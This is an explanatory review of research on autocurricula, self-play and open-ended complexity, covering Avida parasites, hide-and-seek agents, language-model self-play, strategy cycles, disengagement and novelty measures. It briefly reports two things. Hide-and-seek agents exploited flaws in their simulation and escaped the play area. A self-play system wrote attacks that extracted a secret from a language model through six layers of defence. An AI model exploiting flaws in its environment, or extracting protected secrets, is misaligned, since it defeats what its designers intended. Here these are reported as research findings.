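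An AI agent becomes only as clever as its training tasks require, and someone has to design each new task. Leibo and colleagues call this the "problem problem". They propose that interaction between species solved it in nature, because each species' innovations change the environment that other species must adapt to. Early photosynthesisers, for example, produced most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it. An autocurriculum is a sequence of challenges that adapting agents create for one another in this way.

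Leibo and colleagues define a challenge as a change in how well one policy does relative to others. By this definition, even the two penny players challenge each other whenever one switches between playing mostly heads and mostly tails, since this reverses the other's best choice. But playing tails instead of heads takes no skill. In richer games, an agent has to learn both which strategy to choose and how to carry it out through a long series of elementary actions. A change of strategy by one side can then require the other to learn an entirely new set of skills. Leibo and colleagues argue that this pressure pushes learners out of mediocre solutions where they would otherwise stay stuck.

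Co-adaptation also changes how agents explore. A lone learner usually has to give up some reward to explore, because it must try actions that look inferior. When opponents keep changing, an agent meets new situations even if it always takes the action it rates highest. Leibo and colleagues call this exploration by exploitation.

Cooperation can create challenges too. Suppose herders share a pasture. Each gains by grazing more animals, but if they all do so, they ruin the grass. They can agree to punish anyone who overgrazes, but punishing is a burden that each herder would rather leave to the others. If they hire a guard, someone has to watch the guard. Leibo and colleagues suggest that solving one such dilemma always creates another somewhere else, and that the sequence may grow in scope and complexity. They support the idea with examples rather than a proof, and list a formal version of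 it as an open question.

In this theory, complexity won't necessarily keep growing, because an autocurriculum can cycle through the same challenges, as in rock, paper, scissors. Leibo and colleagues answer "Perhaps not" to the question of whether autocurricula would generate enough variety to solve the problem problem. They think humans escaped such cycles because long cultural memory lets innovations accumulate.

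Six years later, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, still presented the arms race as a hypothesis. They give agents artificial genes and reward each agent partly for others' success, in proportion to the genes they share. They tested this only in simple cooperation dilemmas between pairs of agents on a network, where agents cooperated with sufficiently close relatives, as biological theory predicts. They expect an arms race of strategies in richer environments with limited resources and changing populations, but say that the available strategies and the agents' capacity to learn would limit its growth.

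### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Testing whether co-adaptation itself raises complexity requires a measure fixed in advance and a comparison group that evolves without opponents. Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014) used both in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, a study run in Avida, another system of self-copying programs.

In their version, a host program obtains the resources it needs to reproduce by performing at least one of nine logic functions on binary numbers. The only logical operation in the programs' instruction set is NAND, which returns 0 if two bits are both 1, and 1 otherwise. The other functions must be built from NANDs, and a function's complexity is the smallest number of NANDs it requires. NOT, which reverses a bit, requires one. EQU, which returns 1 if two bits are equal and 0 otherwise, is the most complex of the nine and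 requires five. The shortest program that performs EQU needs nearly 20 instructions that fit together exactly.

A parasite can infect a host if they share at least one function, and it then takes 80 per cent of the host's processor time. Every run began with hosts that could perform only NOT, and complex functions brought no greater reward than simple ones.

Zaman and colleagues ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without, each for about 8,000 generations, counted at the ancestral host's rate of reproduction. EQU evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. Average complexity also rose faster and much higher with parasites, even though the analysis included 12 runs in which the parasites died out.

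Complexity rose a little in the hosts that evolved alone because their ancestor was already as simple as a viable host could be, so mutations could only increase its complexity. This rise didn't depend on adaptation. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould compared this kind of drift to a drunk who staggers at random outside a pub and eventually ends up at the kerb, because the wall stops him on the other side. Without the parasite-free group, researchers might have mistaken the drift for the effect of an arms race.

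A host can escape its parasites by switching to a function they cannot perform, but that function need not be harder to perform. In most runs, the first new function was NAND, which is as simple as NOT. Performing EQU also gives no protection against parasites that can perform it. Zaman and colleagues therefore concluded that an arms race could not by itself explain the rise in complexity. Hosts and parasites could just as well have alternated between two simple functions.

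A kind of memory in the parasite population prevented this. Parasites often evolved to perform four or five functions, including ones that most hosts had given up, while a typical host performed just one. A host that went back to an old function was therefore likely to meet a parasite that could still attack it. As parasites came to perform the simpler functions, only hosts that performed harder ones were safe.

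Several further treatments tested this explanation by changing what the hosts faced:

| Treatment | Parasites | Host complexity compared with no parasites | Compared with full coevolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | Coevolving for the first half of the run, then none | Higher | Lower |
| Frozen | A constant mix of types from halfway through an earlier run | Higher | Lower |
| Replayed | A mix that changed as in an earlier run, whatever the hosts did | Higher | Lower |
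| Challenge | One resistant host and one infectious parasite at a time, for 50 rounds | No clear difference | Lower |

The challenge treatment kept the back-and-forth of attack and defence but removed the population, which also removed most of the advantage of remembering old hosts. Complexity then rose no further than it did without parasites. The frozen and replayed treatments kept a varied population of parasites but stopped it from responding to the hosts. Variety alone raised complexity, and letting the parasites respond raised it further. The frozen result is more convincing than the replayed one, because 30 of the host populations in the replayed treatment drove their parasites extinct and then had no enemies for the rest of the run. This happened in only 3 of 49 in the frozen treatment.

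Coevolution also made it easier for hosts to change. Zaman and colleagues tried every possible single mutation of the most common host program at the end of each run. Mutations that swapped one function for another, which let a host escape its parasites in one step, were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites as in hosts that had evolved without them.

An earlier Avida experiment had produced EQU in 23 of 50 populations by rewarding programs more for each harder function, which guided them through steps the researchers had designed. The parasites did almost as well without any designed rewards, as Leibo and colleagues would expect of an autocurriculum. But the researchers still supplied the nine functions, and the scale stops at five. When Zaman and colleagues started hosts with EQU, complexity fell and then settled at apparently the same level as in populations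 that started with NOT. The parasites therefore seem to have sustained a particular level of complexity rather than raising it indefinitely.

### Competition mixed with cooperation

Hosts and parasites only compete, but most agents also have partners. Moran and Pollack's *Effects of Cooperative and Competitive Coevolution on Complexity* compares cooperation and competition using finite state machines, which have a limited number of internal states. At each step, a machine outputs a symbol that depends on its state, then moves to a new state that depends on the old one and on the symbol it receives from the other player. In a prediction game, a machine scores by predicting the other's symbols. The game is cooperative if the other machine gains from being predicted, and competitive if it gains from avoiding prediction.

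A simple case shows how such a game could drive complexity up. Suppose one machine outputs a pattern that repeats every n symbols, and a second machine with m states predicts it perfectly. Each symbol the second machine receives then matches the one it just output, so its current state fully determines the next one. With m states, it must repeat itself within m steps, so it can match the pattern only if m is at least n. The first machine can therefore avoid perfect prediction by making its pattern longer than m symbols, and the second can predict it perfectly again if it gains enough states.

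Moran and Pollack devised a measure of complexity for these machines and compared how it grew under different relationships and under genetic drift, in which traits change by chance without selection. Pure competition and pure cooperation both produced more complexity than drift, and systems that mixed the two reached significantly higher complexity than either alone. One plausible reason is that a machine with both a cooperative partner and an opponent must be predictable to the partner but unpredictable to the opponent. Neither a short repeating pattern, which both could predict, nor random-looking output, which neither could predict, would meet both requirements.

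Later work added noise to the game and again found that mixed relationships produced the most complexity. Another follow-up pruned away the parts of the evolved machines that did not help them succeed, and found that much of the structure could be useless. Biologists call such features spandrels, after the spaces between arches that exist only because of how a building fits together. The complexity measure can therefore rise as a machine's structure grows, even if the machine can do no more than before.

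### Hide-and-seek

In the Avida experiment, researchers knew every function a host could perform. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used a setting whose strategies they could not list beforehand in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place.

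Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned a point at every step if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned the reverse. Apart from a penalty for leaving the play area, there were no other rewards, so nothing directly encouraged the agents to touch the boxes or ramps. The agents nevertheless went through six phases:

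| Games played, in millions (approximate) | Side | New strategy |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 | Hiders | Build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 | Seekers | Use ramps to jump into the shelters |
| 110 | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| 380 | Seekers | "Surf" on top of a box to the shelter |
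| Later | Hiders | Lock every box before building a shelter |

Baker and colleagues had expected the fourth phase to be the last, since it seemed to leave the seekers without any tools. But the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp to get onto the box, and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents push themselves along even when they weren't on the ground, and a box moved with the agent holding it. A human player would have no reason to expect this move. The agents found other flaws in the simulation too, and some hiders escaped from the play area, using boxes as shields.

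Baker and colleagues described the six phases but did not measure their complexity. They tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many the agents locked, which only helps to show when each change in behaviour happened. Reward would not measure complexity either. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock them all.

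Baker and colleagues also retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world and compared them with agents that started from scratch or had previously learned by curiosity. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, including one that required them to remember where they had started. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at counting hidden objects. They also learned to build a shelter around a cylinder more slowly than the agents that started from scratch, although shelters had been the hiders' main defence. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately.

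The curious agents, which earned rewards for reaching situations they had rarely seen before, also served as a comparison without an arms race. They moved boxes a good deal when the algorithm tracked only where the boxes were, but much less when it tracked everything in view. Competition therefore directed the competing agents toward useful objects without anyone specifying which objects mattered. However, this comparison changes the reward as well as removing the opponents' adaptation, so it doesn't isolate co-adaptation as freezing the parasites did in Avida.

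Competition alone was not enough. Fewer phases appeared when the layout varied less from game to game, and training did not converge when each learning update used too little data. Reaching the fourth phase took 34 hours of training and 31.7 billion frames of simulated play. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the environment limits the possible strategies and probably would not produce a seventh phase without additions.

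Later systems have tried to make those additions automatically. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes MAESTRO, which varies both the opponent and the level in which the learner faces it. MAESTRO keeps a collection of past opponents and, for each one, a set of levels on which the learner falls well short of the best possible result. The learner then trains on the most difficult pairings. In a laser tag game the levels came to have more walls, and in a car-racing game the tracks came to have more sharp turns. Wall density is easy to measure, but it describes the level rather than the agent's strategy.

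### Self-play in language models

Self-play, in which a learner trains against current or past versions of itself, long predates the hide-and-seek experiments. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, used it in the 1990s, and the Go and chess programs of the 2010s used it to surpass the best human players. These programs learned to play particular games. More recently, researchers have studied whether self-play can teach a language model something useful outside the game.

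Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained language models on three games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker called Kuhn poker, and a simple negotiation game. A single model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move, and learned only from who won. Liu and colleagues then tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, without having trained it on any benchmark problems. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The average scores, in per cent, were:

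| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play outperformed imitation for every model, but imitation accounts for much of the improvement for some models. The smallest model gained 5.7 of its 10.5 points from imitation, which involved no adapting opponent. The gains were also much smaller for the last two models, which had already been trained further after learning to predict text. Self-play may therefore have worked partly by teaching the base models to make better use of abilities they already had.

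The game results support the same conclusion. Before training, the base model won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5 per cent. Some of the later improvement probably came from learning to make legal moves in the right format. After self-play on all three games, the model won an average of 59.5 per cent across those games and three new ones, compared with 57.6 per cent for the ordinary instruction-tuned version without self-play.

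Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that never changed, which is closer to the frozen treatment in Avida. Performance collapsed when the opponents played at random. Against a fixed language model, the learner improved at first, then levelled off once it had found ways to exploit its opponent. One learner's win rate against a fixed Gemini model rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent, while the self-play model kept winning 50 to 53 per cent of its games against the version of itself from 16 steps earlier.

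Liu and colleagues take the steady win rate as a sign that self-play kept the challenge at the right level, but a model would also break even against its recent self if it had stopped improving or was cycling through the same strategies. The benchmark scores are better evidence, since self-play raised them more than fixed opponents did. But the opponents differed in strength as well as in whether they adapted. The model lost every game against Gemini at first, and a learner that always loses gets no information about which of its moves were better than others. To separate the effects of strength and adaptation, researchers could train a new model against the recorded sequence of opponents from an earlier self-play run, as Zaman and colleagues did with their replayed parasites.

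To look for a mechanism, Liu and colleagues also had another language model, GPT-4.1, search the games and solutions to mathematics problems for three patterns of reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case reasoning appeared in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. Expected-value calculations, which are central to poker, appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions. These figures fit the idea that reasoning habits carry over from games to mathematics, but they don't establish that the games caused the better answers.

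Self-play can also make a model's reasoning simpler. In one version of the training, the models gradually stopped reasoning and wrote little more than their moves. Liu and colleagues prevented this by keeping a separate running average of the results for each role in each game, and rewarding the model only for doing better than that average. This matters because some roles have an advantage unrelated to how well the model reasons, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe.

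None of these results measures the complexity of the models' strategies, and the games leave little room for it to grow. Perfect play in tic-tac-toe always ends in a draw, and Kuhn poker has a known equilibrium. Liu and colleagues mention two systems from other researchers that give language models more freedom. In Absolute Zero, a model generates its own coding tasks, and in Foundation Model Self-Play, language models write and revise the programs that compete. Such systems can keep adding tasks or strategies after a small fixed game would have run out of them.

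## Why the growth stops, and what has prolonged it

In 1990 the computer scientist Danny Hillis used co-adaptation to design sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. He evolved the networks together with the lists, and rewarded a list when the networks failed to sort it. This worked much better than testing the networks on random lists, and other researchers hoped that such arms races could produce endless progress. *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) reports that this rarely happens. The two sides may keep returning to earlier strategies, or one may get so far ahead that neither can learn from the other, and nobody has found a general solution. An arms race that avoids both problems may still miss important strategies or run out of new ones.

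### Strategies that beat one another in a circle

In self-play, an agent searches for a strategy that beats its current one. This produces steady progress only if a strategy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, which isn't true in rock, paper, scissors, where the moves beat each other in a cycle. Most games combine such cycles with differences in overall strength. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) shows how to separate the two.

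Let φ(v, w) be the payoff to agent v against agent w. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Give each agent a rating f(v), equal to its average payoff against everyone in the pool, including itself. Every payoff then splits into two parts:

φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w)

The part in square brackets is transitive because, on its own, it would always favour the higher-rated agent. The remainder, c, is cyclic. The ratings average zero, so the transitive part accounts for v's entire average payoff, and v's cyclic payoffs must sum to zero. An agent's gains from the cyclic part against some opponents therefore equal its losses from it against others.

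Here is an example with three agents, where each row gives one agent's payoffs:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −4 | 0 | −1 |

C has the lowest rating and A the highest, so on ratings alone C would lose to A by 2. The cyclic part adds 3 in C's favor, so C wins by 1. Self-play that starts with A therefore finds C, then B, and returns to A after three steps, even though each new agent beats the last. If the cyclic part added less than 2, A would beat both B and C, and self-play would stop at A.

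Ratings also depend on which agents are in the pool. Adding an exact copy of C lowers A's average to 0.5 and raises B's to 1, so B becomes the top-rated agent although no agent plays differently. The Nash equilibrium is more stable. It gives A and C weights of 4/9 each and B a weight of 1/9, and a second copy of C would only split C's share. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore compare whole populations by the result when each uses its best mixture of agents against the other.

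### The spinning top

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at both ends because there are few ways to play almost perfectly and few ways to lose to everyone. In between, players of similar skill can have many styles, each with its own strengths and weaknesses.

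"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that real games contain extremely long cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. For example, Go programs could use their first moves to exchange identification numbers, then look up who should win in a shared table. The program listed as the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of results, including a single cycle through all the programs. Filling half the board gives each player enough choices to send about 1,000 bits, so Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The same method gives a cycle of 47 strategies in tic-tac-toe. No sensible player would use such strategies, and the proof doesn't establish that cycles become rarer among strong strategies.

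To test that, Czarnecki and colleagues examined nine real games. For most of them, they sampled about 1,000 agents from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose. They then sorted the agents into layers. The top layer contains the agents used in an equilibrium of the whole sample, the next contains those used in an equilibrium of the remaining agents, and so on. The layers were largest at middling strength, as the theory predicts. But the samples cover a tiny part of each game, since tic-tac-toe alone has more than 10⁵⁶⁷ distinct strategies. In Colonel Blotto, a game theorists use to study how to divide resources, the layers instead keep growing toward the top.

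Records of human play also appear to fit the theory. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) finds the spinning top in games from two online chess servers. *JiangJun* (2023) finds it in over 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess), where three-way cycles are most common among strategies that win 40 to 60 per cent of the time.

However, counting cycles is likely to produce a bulge in the middle in any game, because a three-way cycle through a strategy needs one opponent that it beats and another that beats it. A strategy with 50 wins and 50 losses can belong to as many as 2,500 cycles, while one with 99 wins and one loss can belong to at most 99. The layers are better evidence because, as Blotto shows, their definition doesn't force them to shrink near the top.

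### Populations and leagues

Training against several opponents at once makes it harder for agents to cycle through the same strategies. In the three-agent example, a new agent that beat A, B and C would be a clear advance. Czarnecki and colleagues prove more generally that if the training population includes a complete layer, any strategy that beats every member must come from a higher layer.

They also tested how many opponents a learner needs. Each run began with the weakest strategies in the sample, and the algorithm repeatedly replaced the oldest one with the weakest strategy that beat the current population on average. Small populations cycled, and somewhat larger ones became stronger before they cycled too. Above a critical size, nearly all the runs on real games reached the strongest strategy. A population of 50 was enough for the chess data, because none of the layers found in *Measuring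 the Non-Transitivity in Chess* was much larger than that. But a learner that reaches the strongest strategy also stops producing new ones, so preventing cycles doesn't make the process open-ended.

Balduzzi and colleagues try to broaden the population instead of searching for one best agent. Their algorithm, called rectified Nash response, finds an equilibrium mixture of the current agents and trains each agent in it only against those it beats or ties. Training agents on their strengths makes them more different from one another. In rock-paper-scissors, training rock against paper would make it more like scissors, and the agents would gradually lose their differences.

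They compared rectified Nash response with self-play and two other population methods, giving each the same number of training steps. One test game was a version of Blotto in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. The other was a related game with continuous choices. Rectified Nash response produced the strongest populations in both games, and in the continuous game it was the only method that widened the range of strategies at every step. Self-play did worst, partly because it kept only its final agent. When the researchers kept all its agents, self-play slightly outperformed the two other population methods in Blotto.

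These gains came in small games, such as one with only 66 ways to divide ten coins among three areas. More diversity does not always help. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that if each agent has its own weakness, their algorithm may produce a large population of specialists, each good at exploiting one opponent. But too little diversity traps training in local cycles that opponents can easily exploit, according to *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021).

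DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the strategy game StarCraft II, using a league of opponents. The main agents played against past and present members of the league. Other agents, called exploiters, searched for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, which the main agents could then learn to fix. The exploiters were not necessarily good all-round players. Czarnecki and colleagues interpret them as an attempt to cover the many styles that exist at one level of skill. AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's highest rank, in 2019.

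### When one side wins everything

Disengagement happens when one population wins every contest. Its members then all have perfect scores and their opponents all have zero, so selection can't distinguish better from worse on either side.

Learners that adjust their strategies gradually face a similar problem. In the Elo model, which many chess and Go organisations use, an agent's probability of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−αd)), where d is its rating advantage and α is a positive constant. P rises with d at a rate of αP(1 − P), which is 0.25α in an even match but only about 0.01α for an agent that already wins 99 per cent of the time. Such an agent therefore gets about 1/25 as much feedback from the same small improvement as one in an even match.

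Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used simple number games to study how coevolution fails. These games let an observer compare how well the players seem to be doing with how good they really are. Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, adapted one of these games to study disengagement. Each individual is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the string with more ones wins a contest. An observer can count the ones, but the algorithm uses only the results of contests.

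Cartlidge and Bullock evolved two populations of 25 binary strings, hosts and parasites, and gave the parasites an advantage by making each mutated digit a one with probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for hosts. In a typical run, the populations separated briefly around generation 150 and again from generation 250 to 500. During these periods selection stopped working, and the strings drifted back under mutation toward averages of 75 ones for parasites and 50 for hosts. Progress resumed only when an unusually large mutation closed the gap between the populations.

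Their remedy was to reward parasites for losing occasionally. Let x be a parasite's score divided by the best parasite's score in that generation. Its reproductive fitness is then

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ²

which is highest when x = λ. With λ = 1, the parasite with the most wins has the highest fitness. With λ = 0.75, the ideal parasite wins three quarters as often as the best one, whose own fitness falls from 1 to 0.89. Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the same run but switched to λ = 0.75 at generation 250, and the long second separation did not occur. When they used this setting from the start, the populations stayed engaged and both reached a consistently high level. Lowering λ further had a cost, because the populations then tended to settle at a mediocre level where neither side pushed the other hard enough.

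Choosing λ in advance requires a rough idea of which side has the advantage and by how much. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge avoid this by monitoring the difference δ between the two populations' average scores. When the difference grows, their algorithm copies some of the leading population's worst members over its best, and some of the trailing population's best members over its worst. In a similar number game, this kept the populations engaged better than an earlier method that adjusts λ automatically, and found good solutions about as well. But it can't reverse complete disengagement. When δ reaches 1, the algorithm makes no substitutions and still can't rank the members of either population.

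Another approach is to keep a "hall of fame" of past champions and test new individuals against them. This discourages cycling because a strategy that can no longer beat old opponents gets a lower score. The parasites in Avida had a similar effect because they could still attack hosts that returned to old functions. A simple hall of fame becomes unwieldy as it grows, so later versions keep only selected opponents.

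### Blind spots

A learner may become very strong and still lose to a simple strategy that its training opponents never used. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. KataGo had learned through self-play and could beat the best human players, but the adversary eventually won more than 97 per cent of their games. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to save. Humans also learned this method and used it to beat top programs.

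The adversary did not play Go well in general, and an early version lost to human amateurs. This forms another circle, in which KataGo beats amateurs, the adversary beats KataGo and amateurs beat the adversary. Self-play did not teach KataGo a reliable defence because its training opponents did not exploit the weakness often enough.

Later work tested several defences, including repeated rounds of training against new adversaries. These protected the programs against known attacks, but freshly trained adversaries could still beat them. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, so the programs and their attackers could keep adapting without producing many fundamentally new ideas.

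Samvelyan describes MADRID, a method that searches for weaknesses in a finished program. He tested it on TiZero, a team of agents trained to play simulated football. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position, repeatedly varies the starting situation in each, and keeps the situations in which TiZero falls furthest short of what a reference team could achieve. One weakness it found involved the offside rule. Because MADRID keeps examples from every part of the pitch, it is less likely than an ordinary opponent to exploit the same flaw again and again.

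### Worlds that run out

Complexity stops growing once agents have exhausted what their environment allows, however good their opponents become. The hide-and-seek agents went through six phases of strategy, and a seventh would probably have required additions to the environment. A larger supply of tasks can delay the stop, but even a very large supply may not prevent it.

AdA, a DeepMind agent, trained in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion possible tasks. Each task combined a layout with one of many games, and the training favoured tasks the agent could learn most from. Novelty levelled off after a month, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to limits on both the richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. They don't separate the two causes, which would require increasing task richness and network size one at a time.

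The number of tasks can also be a misleading measure of variety. Thirty-five binary digits are enough to identify any one of the 25 billion tasks, and many may require almost the same skills. If changing an object's colour created a new task, for example, a designer could multiply the total without giving the agent much more to learn.

POET generates new obstacle courses as it runs. Its first version built them from a fixed set of features, such as gaps, stumps and steps, whose sizes it could vary. The researchers later replaced this with a more flexible way of generating landscapes. They also introduced a running count of courses that were new when POET created them and that an agent eventually solved. In their tests, the count levelled off in the original version but kept rising in the new one until the experiments ended.

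The improved version of POET still evolved only terrain for a simulated walker to cross. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) also point out that POET needs a lot of computing power and has no clear way to apply what its agents have learned to unfamiliar tasks.

### Foundation models as inventors and judges

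A task generator can produce endless trivial variations, so it needs a way to recognise the interesting ones. Hughes and colleagues suggest that foundation models could both invent new tasks and select the best, because their training data contains much evidence of what people find interesting. In a system called OMNI-EPIC, a language model does this by writing new environments as code and judging which would be worth learning. Pantè and colleagues note that this works only in simulators that let a program create new environments.

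Pantè and colleagues use a foundation model only as a judge. Their system trains a team of agents on battles in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a standard set of cooperative tasks. After each stage, the foundation model, which can interpret video, receives footage of the team playing, the win rate and a list of earlier tasks. It then recommends what the team should try next.

Video can reveal progress that the win rate misses. In one example, the team lost every match, although it had gained a clear advantage in numbers and needed to defeat only one more enemy. A method based on scores might have treated the task as too difficult, but the video model recommended more training on it, and the win rate rose to about 80 per cent. Like a disengaged population, the team got no useful information from its results, but the video model detected how close it was to winning.

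Pantè and colleagues report that their system produced more effective training sequences than methods based on numerical scores or on text alone. Running the video model took about 1 per cent of the total training time. But the system matches each recommendation to an existing list of tasks, so it can improve their order but doesn't add new ones. The agents' success is also evidence that they learned better, rather than that the system would keep producing novelty.

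Foundation Model Self-Play, which Aaron Dharna and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a language model to invent strategies rather than tasks. The model writes each strategy as a computer program, then uses the program's results to write a new one. An ordinary learner adjusts its existing strategy a little at a time, but a language model can make large changes, such as replacing a simple rule for chasing an opponent with a program that plans several moves ahead.

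The most successful version keeps a varied collection of programs and replaces one when it finds a better program of a similar kind. In Car Tag, a pursuit game, it found a wide variety of methods and outperformed strong strategies written by people. In another test, one side wrote attacks to extract a secret from a language model and broke through six levels of defence. The system could then write defences against those attacks.

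Writing strategies as code removes the fixed list of actions that kept the penny players from inventing anything new. A program can always become longer or combine existing methods in another way. However, a system can use only the programs that its language model can write and its tests can tell apart. Pursuit games may also stop rewarding more elaborate programs well before the model can no longer write new ones.

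### How researchers measure lasting novelty

The most widely used test of lasting novelty in artificial life grew out of work by Mark Bedau and Norman Packard in the early 1990s. It treats an evolving system as a changing collection of components, which may be genes, whole genotypes or species. Each component has a counter that rises as long as the component survives. The resulting numbers, called evolutionary activity statistics, are meant to distinguish useful innovations from mutations that quickly disappear.

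A component can also survive by luck. Researchers therefore compare the system with a "shadow" version, in which births, deaths and mutations occur at the same rates but selection is random. A component counts as adaptive only if it accumulates more activity than would be expected from luck alone. To qualify as unbounded, a system must keep producing new adaptive components while either their diversity or their average activity continues to grow. The penny players would fail because no third action would appear, even though their two actions could accumulate activity forever.

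In 1998, Bedau, Packard and Emile Snyder reported unbounded activity in the fossil record but not in the artificial systems they examined. A few years later, Alastair Channon's Geb became the first artificial system to pass the test for unbounded activity. Geb is a simulated world in which organisms with evolving neural networks compete to survive and reproduce, without a goal set by the researcher.

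Passing the test has not settled whether Geb is open-ended in any stronger sense. The test covers a limited period, and its result depends on what the researchers choose to count as a component. It can also show that new components are adaptive without showing that they are complex or interesting. Arend Hintze's simple evolving program raises the same doubt about formal tests in general.

The MODES toolbox, which Emily Dolson and colleagues published in 2019, addresses part of this problem by measuring change, novelty, diversity and complexity separately. It first removes organisms whose descendants soon die out. Change then counts the surviving types that were absent at the previous measurement, while novelty counts only those that have never appeared before. If a population cycled through rock, paper and scissors strategies, change could stay high forever, but novelty would fall to zero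 after the first cycle.

Four measurements give a fuller picture than a single verdict, but researchers still have to decide what counts as a type, how to measure complexity, and how long a lineage must last before its members count. Too short a period lets through mutations that are about to disappear, while too long a period may exclude real innovations that later ones quickly replace, as would happen in a fast arms race.

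Another approach is to test whether complexity grows further in a larger system. Channon did this in Geb by varying the size of the world, which limits the population, and the maximum number of neurons in each organism. The complexity of the most complex organisms eventually stopped rising when he increased only one of these, but when he increased both, it kept rising across the whole range he tested, in experiments that took years of computing time. Similar experiments could help separate the two limits that Hughes and colleagues identify in AdA.

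However, maximum complexity in Geb rose only with the logarithm of whichever limit was lower, so each doubling of both limits added about the same amount. Ten such increases would require a world that could hold 1,024 times as many organisms, each with up to 1,024 times as many neurons.

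## Chaos in the learning process

Learners that have stopped producing anything new can still be very hard to predict, even if their set of actions is fixed and their learning rule is deterministic. When the learning is chaotic, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster who knows the rule, the payoffs and almost the exact starting point may therefore be badly wrong within a few hundred rounds.

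### The forecast horizon

Imagine two copies of the same learning system that start a tiny distance d₀ apart. In a chaotic system, the distance after t rounds is roughly

d(t) = d₀ e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, defined as the value that (1/t) ln[d(t)/d₀] approaches as d₀ shrinks to zero and t grows. The two copies draw together if λ is negative, while the gap between them grows by the same factor, on average, in every round if λ is positive. A system with many variables has an exponent for each independent direction in which its state can change, but the largest one soon largely determines how the gap changes. The formula holds only while the gap is small, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

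Now let d₀ be the error in a forecaster's measurement of the starting state, and E the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast fails at the time T when d₀e^(λT) = E. Solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

T = ln(E/d₀) / λ

If λ is 0.1 per round and the initial error is one millionth, the error reaches one tenth after ln(100,000)/0.1, or about 115 rounds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000)/0.1, or about 69 rounds. The forecaster would need a measurement 100,000 times more accurate to double the original horizon.

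The two replicator learners in matching pennies are much easier to forecast. A small error grows only roughly in proportion to time, so the Lyapunov exponent is zero. Reducing the initial error by a factor of a thousand makes the forecast last about a thousand times longer.

The prediction horizon comes entirely from imperfect measurement. Someone with the exact starting state and exact arithmetic could calculate any later round by applying the rule repeatedly, though even they would have no general method for answering some questions about the long run.

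### From rock, paper, scissors to random games

Matching pennies can't be chaotic when the players learn continuously. The state is a point in a square, and its path can never cross itself, because each state determines what follows. In two dimensions, this allows only fairly simple paths, such as loops and spirals. Chaos in continuous time needs at least three dimensions. Rock, paper, scissors has four, since each player's mixed strategy contains two probabilities that can vary independently.

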